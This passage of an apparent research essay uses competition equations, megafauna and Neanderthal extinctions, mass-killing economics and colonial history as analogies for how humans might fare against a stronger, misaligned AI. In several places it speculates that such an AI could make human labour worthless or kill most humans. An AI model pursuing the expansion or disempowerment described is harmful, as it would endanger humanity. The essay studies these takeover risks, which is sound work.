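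| α₁₂ | K₂ | Places taken from the weaker species (α₁₂K₂) | Weaker species settles at | Stronger species settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 of 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 of 100 | 44 | 187 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 of 100 | 11 | 297 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 120 of 100 | 0 | 400 |

The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much each member of the stronger species reduces what is available to the weaker one. At α₁₂ = 0.8, the two species need much the same things, and the weaker one dies out. At 0.3, it survives at a bit under half its former number. But the outcome also depends on K₂, the number of its own members the stronger species can support. If K₂ rises above about 333, to 400 for example, the weaker species dies out even at α₁₂ = 0.3, although each member of the stronger species takes no more from it than before.

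The outcome depends on both the overlap in needs and the growth of the stronger party, because the model multiplies the two. A small overlap protects the weaker species only until the stronger one reaches a certain size. Long coexistence is weak evidence of safety if the stronger party is still growing.

The condition for survival does not include the weaker species' growth rate, r₁, so breeding faster would not save the species. Slower breeding only prolongs the decline. If r₁ is 2 per cent a year, the population in the bottom row of the table shrinks by just 0.4 per cent a year once few members remain, and takes over 170 years to halve.

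Hunting changes this because it adds deaths that the equations leave out. In the second row of the table, the weaker species can grow at 40 per cent of its maximum rate when it is rare. A small animal with a maximum growth rate of 50 per cent a year could then survive hunters who killed nearly a fifth of its population each year. An animal with a maximum of 5 per cent, roughly the rate for elephants, would die out if hunters killed more than 2 per cent a year. Predators usually decline when their prey becomes scarce, but human hunters can live on plants and small game and still kill a mammoth whenever they meet one.

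### The large mammals that died out as humans spread

Megafauna are large animals, which in much of this research means mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the share of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) that each continent lost, mostly between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago.

| Continent | Genera before | Genera lost | Share lost | Modern humans arrived (years ago) |
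|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 10 | 21% | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 26 | 9 | 35% | 40,000 to 48,000 |
| North America | 47 | 34 | 72% | 12,000 to 20,000 |
| South America | 60 | 50 | 83% | 8,000 to 16,000 |
| Australia | 16 | 14 | 88% | 44,000 to 65,000 |

Some of these genera survived elsewhere, such as horses, which disappeared from North America but not from Eurasia. The largest animals did worst. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survived. Few people were around to cause this, only about five million worldwide in 8000 BCE, near the end of the extinctions.

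Scientists have argued for two centuries about whether humans or the climate caused the extinctions of large mammals. The geography of the losses favours the human explanation. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) mapped 177 large mammal species that had died out globally or on one continent, and compared losses across 229 countries and regions. Losses were lightest in sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved. They were heavier where earlier kinds of human, such as Neanderthals, had lived, and heaviest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human to arrive. This division explains about 64 per cent of the variation in losses between places, while the best combination of temperature and rainfall changes explains about 20 per cent. However, humans reached only a handful of landmasses independently, so the 229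 places provide far fewer than 229 independent tests.

Climate also does not easily explain the timing of the losses. Svenning and colleagues point out that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not kill large animals disproportionately. Elephants and their relatives had lived through repeated climatic upheavals during 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America. In Australia, a drop in buried spores from fungi that grow on dung shows that large herbivores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady.

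Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used genomes to estimate the past breeding populations of 139 surviving species. They found that 91 per cent had declined, whereas the survivors should have multiplied if the extinctions had simply left them more food. The team then fitted a model to the effects of climate before 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later population sizes. Its predictions were good at first but became far too high in the last 50,000 years, and a model based on the date of human arrival did better.

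The main problem with the hunting explanation is that archaeologists have found little evidence of hunting. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that archaeological sites with megafauna remains are rare. A cut leg bone from an extinct Australian kangaroo now looks doubtful as evidence. According to *Australia's First Peoples* (2025), someone probably cut the bone after it had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. In South America, people may have lived alongside the megafauna for 2,500 years before it began to decline. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* links the decline to the later appearance of a spear point suited to big game. But it also notes that the guanaco, a relative of the llama, survived even though it was probably the animal people hunted most.

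The strongest statistical case that climate caused the decline of large animals comes from North America. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many animals and people were alive. Each date is uncertain by decades or centuries, so Stewart and colleagues repeated the analysis across many possible sequences of dates. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but the animals became scarcer when the climate cooled. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) had analysed the same dates without allowing for this uncertainty, and linked three declines to hunting and five to climate. Critics objected that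 nobody has an accurate guide to population sizes in those years, and Stewart and colleagues (2022) restated their finding in a reply.

Even if the dates are a good guide, the test may miss the effect of hunting. Animals that breed slowly decline whenever hunting exceeds a low threshold, even if the number of hunters stays level, so their numbers need not track human numbers. Cooling in North America also cannot explain losses in Australia about 30,000 years earlier.

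The studies by Sandom, Bergman and Svenning and their colleagues all come from Aarhus University and share Svenning as an author, so they are less independent than they might appear. Outside that group, the question remains open. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) calls the South American evidence inconclusive, and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) describes the wider debate as extensive. Still, the worldwide pattern of extinctions is very hard to explain without people. Climate probably affected when some populations died out, especially in the north.

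Africa's losses may have been lighter because its animals adapted to human hunters as the hunters slowly improved, which would mean that sudden gaps in capability are more dangerous than gradual ones. Or the vulnerable species may have died out earlier, in which case a gradual encounter only spread the losses over a longer time. Africa's largest herbivores were already becoming less diverse more than a million years ago, long before modern humans existed.

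### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison, since they made tools, hunted large animals and could have children with modern humans. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) puts their overlap with modern humans in Europe at 5,000 years or more. That is at least 200 generations, so few Neanderthals or modern humans could have known that one group was replacing the other.

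*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) sorts explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups: competition, environmental change, small population size and interbreeding. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

The argument for competition is that Neanderthals and modern humans wanted the same game and places to live, which would make α₁₂ high. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) applies Gause's principle and suggests that the mere presence of modern humans could have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. Nobody has substantiated direct fighting between the two. The paper also finds that the area suitable for Neanderthals held steady or grew while their population shrank, so climate alone does not explain the decline well. But nobody can measure how much food one species took from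 the other, and the case for competition rests mainly on the timing.

Small populations can die out through bad luck, such as a hard winter or a generation with too few daughters. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) cites estimates of the total Neanderthal population ranging from 5,000 to 150,000. In its simulations of Spain and Portugal, a dense Neanderthal population with a high birth rate was resilient enough to survive unless something sudden happened to it.

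Genetic decline looks unlikely to have caused the Neanderthals' extinction, at least in northwestern Europe, although some researchers have suspected that inbreeding in small groups slowly ruined their health. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) examined DNA from 27 individuals found in Belgium and France, all from roughly the species' last 12,000 years. These Neanderthals showed no sign of the mating between close relatives known from Siberian ones, and harmful mutations did not build up over time. Their population could still have been too small to survive.

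Geneticists date the interbreeding from DNA. A child of a mixed couple inherits Neanderthal DNA in long segments, which break into shorter pieces with each generation. Long segments in an ancient skeleton therefore mean that the person lived soon after the mixing. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* (2021) placed the mixing between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues, with better genomes from Germany and Czechia, now date it to about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. All non-Africans whose genomes have been sequenced descend from this mixing, and 2 to 3 per cent of their ancestry is Neanderthal.

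Interbreeding alone might have ended the Neanderthals as a separate population, if small groups of modern humans kept joining them and diluted their ancestry. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in the Belgian and French Neanderthals, who overlapped with modern humans in the region from about 47,000 years ago. Still, mixed children may have grown up mostly among modern humans, which would leave no trace in Neanderthal bones.

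Neanderthals have living descendants, but no Neanderthal community has existed for some 40,000 years. If six billion people each carry 2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, the total is roughly equivalent to 120 million Neanderthals, hundreds of times the highest estimate of their late population. Most of that total consists of copies of the same DNA fragments.

Some of the modern humans who met Neanderthals also died out. The German and Czech genomes come from a small, closely related population, with perhaps 300 breeding members, that left no detectable descendants among later peoples. Other early modern humans, in Romania and Bulgaria, had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations, but they also contributed little or nothing to later populations, so their interbreeding preserved little or no Neanderthal ancestry.

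### Domesticated animals and their wild relatives

A few species multiplied because humans took control of them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, once ranged across Europe, Asia and North Africa. The last known one died in Poland in 1627, but there are now roughly 1.5 billion domestic cattle. Svenning and colleagues report that one or both species of domestic camel also outlived their wild forms.

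In the equations, domestication is like making α₁₂ negative, so that each additional human adds to the number of animals. If α₁₂ were −0.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, the increase in K₂ from 200 to 400 that wiped out the weaker species before would instead raise the level at which it settles from about 117 to about 136.

Wild animals lacked the protection that humans gave livestock. Bergman and colleagues estimate that the total number of wild megafauna has fallen by more than 90 per cent in 50,000 years. Humans' support for cattle also harmed the wild aurochs, because the herds grazed land that the aurochs needed.

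Cattle have many descendants but fare badly by almost any other measure a person would care about. Humans choose which of them breed, confine them, and kill most of them long before old age. Their numbers also depend on their usefulness, and horse populations fell when engines replaced horses. Humans have domesticated only a small fraction of large mammal species, so a species chosen at random was unlikely to become useful to them.

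Since the early 1960s, Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800 per cent and its bison population by more than 16,000 per cent, both from very low starting points. Svenning and colleagues credit greater public tolerance for these recoveries. The animals don't have to be useful to people to survive, but they do depend on voters and farmers continuing to tolerate them, and there are already calls to control their numbers.

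### The argument that conflict usually settles down

Examples from nature are also the evidence for the hopeful view, described earlier, that powerful agents with conflicting goals tend towards mutualism, avoidance or indifference. In the essay that makes this case, bees worry about the rise of humans 12,000 years ago. They would have been wrong to expect extermination, because humans benefit from pollination. Jellyfish and swimmers can hurt each other, but swimming away is easier than waging war on jellyfish. Humans mostly don't notice plankton. The author expects the same range of outcomes between humans and a misaligned artificial general intelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers wanted). He grants that greater capability would make it easier to kill humans, but says it would also make it easier to avoid them or work with them.

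His best argument is that destroying an opponent usually gets harder the further it goes, because desperate survivors hide, sabotage and retaliate. This is why rival gangs and companies more often divide a market than try to destroy each other. He adds that humans, unlike ants, can talk. People might well pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job, and an AI could easily explain what it wanted from people.

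The obvious objection is that this assumes the two sides have comparable power, as rival gangs do but mammoths and humans did not. A mammoth could kill a hunter, but mammoths could not make wiping them out dangerous for humanity as a whole.

That reply does not account for bees or plankton, which survive with almost no power over humans. The competition equations help explain why. Plankton are mostly safe because they need very little that humans use, so α₁₂ is close to zero. Bees are mostly safe because they provide a service that is hard to replace. Neither reason applies to a species that needs the same land and energy as the stronger party and has nothing essential to offer it. Even a small overlap could become fatal if the stronger party kept growing, as an expanding AI economy might.

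The essay also counts cases in a way that favours its conclusion. Most pairs of species barely interact, so harmless relationships will always be the majority. Between 72 and 88 per cent of large mammal genera disappeared on the continents where *Homo sapiens* was the first human to arrive. The author accepts that human indifference has devastated rainforest species but treats such cases as a small part of the total. His claim that greater capability leaves the odds unchanged also fits poorly with Sandom and colleagues' map, which shows the heaviest losses among animals that met skilled human hunters with no earlier exposure to people.

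The essay sets a very low standard for a good outcome. It classes the relationship between humans and mosquitoes as a non-catastrophic equilibrium because people kill vast numbers of mosquitoes without threatening mosquitoes as a whole. By that standard, an outcome in which an AI killed most humans and left the rest to breed could also count as non-catastrophic.

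## When a stronger group kills, expels or exploits a weaker one

Human rulers who control another people can decide whether to destroy it, whereas one species can drive another to extinction without any animal deciding to. Some rulers have weighed what the people's labour brings them against what they must concede to it. Economists have modelled this calculation to show when killing benefits the rulers. Historians of colonialism have drawn a similar distinction between colonists who wanted workers and colonists who wanted land.

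### When killing pays the group in power

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a country with two groups, one of which holds the government. In each period the groups either keep the peace or go to war. The group in power afterwards decides how to divide the country's income between the two groups and how many of the other group's members to kill. The income comes partly from people's work and partly from resource rents, meaning income from land, minerals or energy beyond the cost of obtaining it.

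Rulers who kill members of a weaker group keep more of the rents, because fewer people claim a share, but they lose the tax on what the dead would have produced. An oil field yields much the same after the killing, but a harvest shrinks because there are fewer people to work the land. Killing is therefore most profitable where rents are large and labour produces little.

Some figures invented for this report show how easily the answer can change. Suppose the rulers must concede 20 a year in rents to the weaker group. If the group's labour brings them 30, they gain 10 a year by keeping it. If its labour brings only 5, they lose 15 a year, and only moral restraint or the cost of violence protects the group.

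| Rents conceded to the weaker group | Rulers' income from its labour | Rulers' yearly gain from keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | +10 |
| 20 | 5 | −15 |
| 2 | 5 | +3 |

In the bottom row, the rulers discriminate freely and hand over only 2 in rents. The group's labour is worth little to them, but it also costs them little to keep the group alive. If a peace treaty or foreign donors then force them to concede 20, the group's income rises tenfold, but the rulers gain a motive for killing. This is why Esteban and colleagues list rules on sharing rents among the conditions that make mass killing more likely, alongside large rents and unproductive labour. Advanced AI could move humans into the middle row if it made their labour nearly worthless while they still held claims on land or energy.

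When a weaker group costs its rulers more than it brings in, patience makes the danger worse. To rulers who value each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, a permanent saving of 15 a year is worth 300 today. If they discount each year by 20 per cent, it is worth only 75. A massacre that cost them 150, through losses such as soldiers and trade, would therefore deter only the impatient rulers. In Thompson's analysis of superintelligence, the danger was short-sightedness, but that holds only as long as people bring in more than they cost.

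### Why the killing tends to be all or nothing

An earlier model, which Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) published under the same title, has simpler algebra because the groups fight at most once. The winners must give the losers a share of government revenue that is at least *f* times the losers' share of the population. If *f* is 0, the winners can give them nothing. If *f* is 1, the losers receive their full proportional share. In slightly simplified notation, the revenue left for the rulers is:

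R = [1 − *f* × (L − M) / (N − M)] × [T × (N − M) / N + E]

- N is the total population before any killing, and L is the number of people in the weaker group.
- M is the number of them the rulers kill.
- T is tax revenue before any killing, which falls in proportion to the population.
- E is revenue from resource rents, which does not fall.

The first bracket is the rulers' share of revenue, which rises as they kill. The second bracket is total revenue, which falls. Suppose that a country has ten million people, four million of them in the weaker group. Taxes bring in 40, rents bring in 60, and *f* is 0.5. (These figures are again invented.)

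| Killed | Total revenue | Weaker group's share | Rulers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 80.0 |
| 500,000 | 98 | 18.4% | 79.9 |
| 1 million | 96 | 16.7% | 80.0 |
| 2 million | 92 | 12.5% | 80.5 |
| 4 million | 84 | 0 | 84.0 |

Killing half a million people slightly reduces the rulers' income, and killing a million leaves it unchanged. After the first million, each death adds more to their income than the one before. The first million deaths reduce the weaker group from 40 to 33 per cent of the population, and the last million reduce it from 14 per cent to zero. Rulers who care only about income therefore kill either nobody or as many people as they can.

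The rulers profit from killing the whole group if *f* is larger than the share of revenue that comes from taxes. That share is 0.4 in this example, so they would profit at *f* = 0.5. At *f* = 0.3, they would receive 88 if they killed nobody and 84 if they killed the whole group, and killing only part of it would not be profitable either.

Esteban and colleagues also include a ceiling on killing, above which foreign powers would send troops. In the example, a credible ceiling anywhere below one million would prevent all the deaths, because a massacre that small would not benefit the killers. A ceiling of two million would permit two million deaths. Foreign pressure for fair sharing and foreign protection of lives can thus have opposite effects, and outsiders who can only press for fair sharing may do harm.

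Small minorities are in more danger than large ones. In a population of ten million, killing a million members of a group of two million reduces its share from 20 to 11 per cent, while killing a million members of a group of nine million reduces its share only from 90 to 89 per cent. When the groups are of similar size, either each group would massacre the other if it won or neither would, and the prospect of a massacre makes both fight harder.

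A people's productivity protects it only if the rulers get some of the product. In the 1830s the Cherokee of Georgia had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, but white Georgians earned little from these and wanted the land, where prospectors had found gold. The United States Army expelled most of the Cherokee in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of some 16,000 died. Esteban and colleagues count expulsion together with killing because both remove a group's claim. But the difference can decide whether a group survives as a people. The Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

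Taken literally, the model implies that when *f* is 1, the rulers profit from eliminating the weaker group as long as there are any rents. The group gets back all the taxes it pays, so the rulers gain nothing from its work. This result is strange, because established democracies come closest to equal treatment and rarely massacre their own citizens. Their courts and elections secure a minority's share of revenue and also make it hard to kill the minority. The warning about fair sharing is more plausible where outsiders impose such sharing on rulers who still have sole control of the army.

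Esteban and colleagues see something like this in Darfur, the region of western Sudan where government-backed militias began mass killings in 2003. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, its productivity was low, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Foreign governments seemed unlikely to intervene quickly. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people lost their homes. The case fits the model well, but it is weaker evidence because the economists chose it themselves.

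### Evidence from wars since 1945

Mass killings took place in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 and in none of 23 interstate wars, according to figures that Esteban and colleagues compiled from three datasets. They argue that this is because the winners of a civil war usually have to share a country and a budget with the losers, so the size of the losing group matters. A defeated foreign state has no claim on the victor's budget.

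Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If a third of interstate wars also involved mass killing, and the wars were independent, the probability of finding none in 23 would be about one in 10,000. But civil and interstate wars differ in other ways. Many interstate wars end without either army governing the other side's civilians, so neither has much opportunity to massacre them. Governments in civil wars also fight guerrillas who depend on villagers for food and shelter. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), the source of the comparison's data on mass killing, found that mass killing was more likely when the guerrillas were strong and had popular support.

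The choice of years also matters, because the period begins just too late to include the Korean War of 1950–53, which involved mass killings, or the Second World War. In the Second World War, Germany murdered millions of civilians in Poland and the Soviet Union, and Japan killed enormous numbers of people in China. Both countries were occupying foreign land that they meant to keep or exploit. The risk of mass killing may depend on whether the victor goes on to govern the defeated population, which would put most colonial conquests in the higher-risk group.

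In the published article, Esteban and colleagues tested the predictions statistically, comparing first countries and then ethnic groups. The results support a link between mass killing and resources such as oil, gas and diamonds. The group-level comparison is valuable because a government that kills usually targets particular groups, and national averages don't show which ones. However, resource wealth may lead to mass killing in other ways. It can fund an army without taxpayers' consent, and it gives rebels something to fight over, so it may cause wars that lead to massacres.

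Other evidence fits the model less well. In their 2010 survey of earlier research, Esteban and colleagues report that mass killing is more common where a few large groups face each other than where there are many small ones, and less common in countries open to trade. However, Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat found the highest risk at middle income levels, whereas the model predicts it where labour is least productive. Many researchers had also found autocracies more likely to kill, but this effect was no longer significant when Esteban and colleagues allowed for killing's tendency to persist from one period to the next and for some other differences between countries.

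The statistics also leave out most of the peoples in greatest danger of extinction. The most widely accepted threshold for a mass killing, according to the 2010 survey, is 50,000 civilian deaths. Murdering every Moriori on the Chatham Islands in 1835 would have caused less than 4 per cent of that many deaths.

### Colonists who want land and rulers who want labour

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe drew a similar contrast without using algebra. He uses *settler colonialism* for cases where colonists come to stay and want native people's land much more than their work. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) argues that such colonies follow a "logic of elimination", which has sometimes led to genocide but is distinct from it. Settlers dissolve native societies and build a new one on the land. They can do this by killing native people, expelling them, or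 absorbing them until nobody remains with a separate claim.

In *Land, Labor, and Difference*, Wolfe uses racial categories as evidence for these motives, comparing African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Aboriginal Australians. In the United States, white people came to classify anyone with a known African ancestor as Black. That rule suited slaveholders, because the children they fathered with enslaved women remained slaves. Officials counted Native Americans by their fraction of native ancestry, so intermarriage reduced the number of people with claims to land. The officials in Tasmania had a similar reason for leaving people of mixed descent out of the count.

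In the economists' terms, land is the rent and native people are the group with a claim on it. Settlers who bring their own farm workers gain nothing from native labour, so nothing offsets that claim. But native labour usually has some value at the start. Wolfe (2013) observes that colonists generally begin by trying to persuade native people to work for them. Often they later bring in other workers, though Wolfe names Andean mining and the Australian cattle industry among the exceptions. *Reflections on the Anthropology of Sovereignty and Settler Colonialism* gives the examples of enslaved Africans in the United States and indentured labourers from South Asia in Guyana. Native workers are then replaceable, and their continued presence challenges the settlers' title to the land.

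Spanish rule in Mexico and Peru depended on native people staying where they were. The Crown took tribute from them and the silver mines relied on their labour, so the Crown had a financial reason to keep them alive. In 1542 it passed the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indians and would have phased out the *encomienda*. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce the laws, and the Crown withdrew some of the restrictions. About 44 per cent of Guatemalans identified as indigenous in the 2018 census, compared with about 3 per cent of people in the United States in 2020.

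The rebellion points to a weakness in both accounts, which treat the stronger party as a single decision-maker. If a village died out, the Crown would lose tribute for generations, but a colonist with an insecure grant of workers would lose much less, especially if he planned to go home rich. On Hispaniola, the miners' demands helped to destroy the Taíno. The Spaniards responded to the shortage of workers by importing enslaved Africans and seizing people from the Bahamas, which they emptied within about thirty years of Columbus's landing. A need for labour protects a people from deliberate extermination, but the demands placed on them can still kill most of them if they are easy to replace.

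Population density could also help explain the difference between Guatemala and the United States. The Spaniards conquered dense farming populations that already paid taxes to native states. Such people are more useful as workers than scattered hunters, and harder to remove. Comparing territories colonised by the same power helps to separate motives from national habits. In India, Britain lived off the taxes and labour of a vast population and settled few colonists, while in Australia British settlers wanted pasture and drove Aboriginal people off it. Argentina had inherited Spanish law and institutions, but when its ranchers wanted the southern grasslands, its army killed, captured or expelled most of the native people there between 1878 and 1885. These comparisons support Wolfe's emphasis on land, although population density varies along with the motive in all of them.

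The cattle stations of northern Australia are a more direct test, because the value of Aboriginal labour changed while the people stayed the same. White workers were scarce there, and station owners let Aboriginal families live on their own country in return for poorly paid or unpaid work. In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should receive equal wages, with full effect from the end of 1968. Many owners then dismissed their Aboriginal stockmen and moved the families off the land. Helicopters and trucks were reducing the need for stockmen in the same years, so the ruling was probably only part of the cause. Still, the fairer rule led some employers to expel people they had previously wanted to keep, though none responded with a massacre.

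Many colonies took land from one people and labour from another. Glenn, in *Settler Colonialism as Structure*, describes how settlers in the United States removed native people to acquire property and used forced labour, including slavery, on it. The motive therefore has to be identified separately for each relationship between two groups, rather than for the colony as a whole.

Wolfe's pattern also looks more regular than it is because scholars of settler colonialism tend to define their field by its outcome, counting only colonies where settlers became the majority and won independence. This definition leaves out Algeria and Kenya, where settlers took the best land but relied heavily on native workers. The settlers there remained a small minority, and native majorities eventually took power. A theory of land and labour should include these cases, because the need for labour may have stopped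 settlers from replacing the native population.

### Fear, ideology and the helots

Many people who commit massacres seem to care little about rents or lost labour. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in camps near Lublin in two days, although many of them worked for the German war effort and Germany was badly short of workers. Nazi leaders feared more uprisings like those in the Warsaw ghetto and the camps of Treblinka and Sobibor. But they had decided to murder Europe's Jews long before, and useful work mostly only delayed a prisoner's death.

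The same regime did respond to the value of labour in its treatment of Soviet prisoners of war. It let about two million of them die by early 1942, largely of hunger, then tried to keep more of them alive as the labour shortage worsened, though huge numbers still died. Nazi ideology allowed economic considerations to change policy much more towards one despised group than towards another, and comparing rents and wages would not predict which group.

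Esteban and colleagues cite the sociologist Michael Mann, who holds that all cases of ethnic cleansing involve material interests. Even if he is right, those interests may not be decisive. In Rwanda in 1994, many killers took their victims' land, cattle and household goods, but the country had no great oil or diamond wealth. Extremists in the government organised the killing during a war with a mainly Tutsi rebel army, while broadcasters described Tutsi civilians as the rebels' accomplices.

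Sparta is a much older case in which rulers needed the people they feared. The helots were unfree farmers whose work fed the Spartan citizens, and many of them were Messenians whose country Sparta had conquered. They greatly outnumbered their masters, and Herodotus writes that seven of them accompanied each Spartan soldier at the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, reports that Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not offend the gods. According to Thucydides, the Spartans once invited the helots to choose the men who had served best in war, supposedly to free them, and about 2,000 came forward. The Spartans secretly killed them, reasoning that the men with the spirit to claim freedom first would also be the first to rebel.

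This does not fit the all-or-nothing result, in which such a small massacre would be pointless. The algebra treats every member of a group as interchangeable, but the Spartans could remove much of the danger of revolt, while losing little labour, by killing likely leaders. These killings kept the helots subject without wiping them out. Messenia became independent only when a Theban army invaded in about 369 BC, some three centuries after the Spartan conquest.

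The economists' calculation can include fear by counting the expected cost of a revolt. The group that costs its rulers 20 a year in rents and brings them 30 in labour gives them a gain of 10. If the rulers believe there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a revolt that would cost them 400, they expect to lose another 20, which turns the gain into a loss of 10. If the true chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss from revolt is only 4, and the rulers would still gain 6 by keeping the group. Propaganda that exaggerates the threat could therefore give rulers a motive for a massacre even if rents and wages stay the same.

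But then the important question is why the rulers believed in the 5 per cent. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that ideology often leads people to see civilians as a deadly threat and killing them as self-defence. We could also add hatred to the calculation, as a benefit the rulers get from killing. With enough terms of this kind, the model would fit any massacre after the event without being able to predict one. It is more useful as the narrower claim that higher rents and less valuable labour make killing more likely if beliefs stay the same. The model also has to take the two groups as given, although rulers and their propagandists often decide who belongs to the group that supposedly poses the threat.

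In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Scott Straus compared African countries that had many of the usual warning signs of genocide. Genocide occurred in Rwanda and Sudan but not in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali or Senegal. He attributes the difference mainly to the stories that founding leaders told about who the nation belonged to. Côte d'Ivoire's first president promoted an inclusive idea of the nation, which made it harder for his successors to justify exterminating part of the population. But the country's cocoa farms also relied on migrants from the north and from neighbouring states, so mass violence against them would have been expensive. A single case cannot show whether the political tradition or the economic interest did more to restrain the country's leaders.

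## What alliances, treaties and resistance won for weaker peoples

A weaker people can try to give a stronger party reasons not to destroy it. It can offer help such as soldiers or trade, make conquest difficult, or appeal to whatever restrains the stronger party, such as religion or voters at home. All of these have won concessions, but concessions are easily lost if the stronger party keeps getting stronger.

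### Why a fair agreement may not last

War destroys things both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two reasons why rational leaders might still fight. The first is that each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, so they disagree about who would win. The second is the commitment problem, where both sides may like a deal now, but nobody can enforce it and one of them will later have a reason to break it.

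Suppose two peoples share a valley that produces 100 units each decade. The stronger people would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today and, because it is growing, a 90 per cent chance in ten years. The winner would take the whole valley, and each side would lose 5 units a decade to war damage.

| | Stronger party's chance of winning | It expects from war | Weaker party expects from war | Stronger party's share in deals both prefer to war |
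|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 55 | 35 | 55 to 65 |
| Ten years later | 90% | 85 | 5 | 85 to 95 |

A 60:40 division suits both sides today. Ten years later, the stronger party still gets 60 from the agreement but could expect 85 from a war, so it gains by breaking the agreement even though its motives haven't changed. It may not have to fight, because it can demand 95 and the weaker party would do no better by refusing.

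If the weaker party sees this coming, it may prefer to fight at once. Suppose it values each decade at 80 per cent of the one before. A war today is then worth 175 to it over the long run. Peace is worth at most 120, even if the stronger party hands over the whole valley for the first ten years. A less patient people, which valued each decade at 60 per cent of the last, would accept that offer, because peace would be worth 107.5 and war only 87.5. In general, no first offer can prevent war when:

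δp₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

- p₁ and p₂ are the stronger party's chances of winning now and later.
- δ is how much the weaker party values each period compared with the one before.
- c is the weaker party's total cost of war, as a share of one period's output.

In the more patient case, c is 0.25, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.01. Fearon stresses that the declining party can fight without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops ASI.

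Forts could protect the weaker party by raising the stronger party's losses in a war from 5 to 35. The stronger party would then expect only 55 from war, less than the 60 it already has. Trade that a war would interrupt, or voters who punished a broken promise, could have the same effect. But none of this helps much if the stronger party's people occupy the land and leave the weaker party to start the war. The weaker party would still expect only 5 from fighting, so it would put up with almost anything. The land it loses would also feed settlers who will want more land.

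Treaties between the United States and Native American nations followed a similar course. Henry Knox, the first Secretary of War, advised Congress that buying out a claim cheaply could prevent much bloodshed and save far more money than it cost. But according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the population balance shifted towards the settlers after 1812, and treaties became a means of acquiring land.

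*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) describes using software to compare the language of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and place them on a scale of harshness. The terms got harsher in the 1820s, as American power grew. A reform in 1871, which gave the House of Representatives more say over agreements, made little difference. Settlers' demand for land also grew in the 1820s, so the timing alone can't show whether that demand or American power made the terms harsher. In 1861 the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed a treaty that let the President, with Congress's consent, change any provision of their earlier ones.

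### Tlaxcala and the conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, perhaps 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan.

Tlaxcala was an independent city-state inside the Aztec empire, and Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes decades of almost continuous warfare between the two. Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* recounts that the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for about two weeks before their lords decided to join him. They supplied thousands of warriors, along with food, porters and guides, and took the Spaniards in when the Mexica drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. AI Impacts puts the force for the final assault in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies from several cities, so the Spaniards made up just over 1 per cent of it at most.

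Tlaxcala's leverage was probably greatest just before Tenochtitlan fell. Afterwards the Spaniards no longer needed help against the Mexica, and more Spaniards kept arriving while smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as well as their enemies. The Crown granted the Tlaxcalans a coat of arms and privileges that, according to Wikipedia, included carrying guns, riding horses and holding noble titles. Tlaxcala's own lords also continued to govern it.

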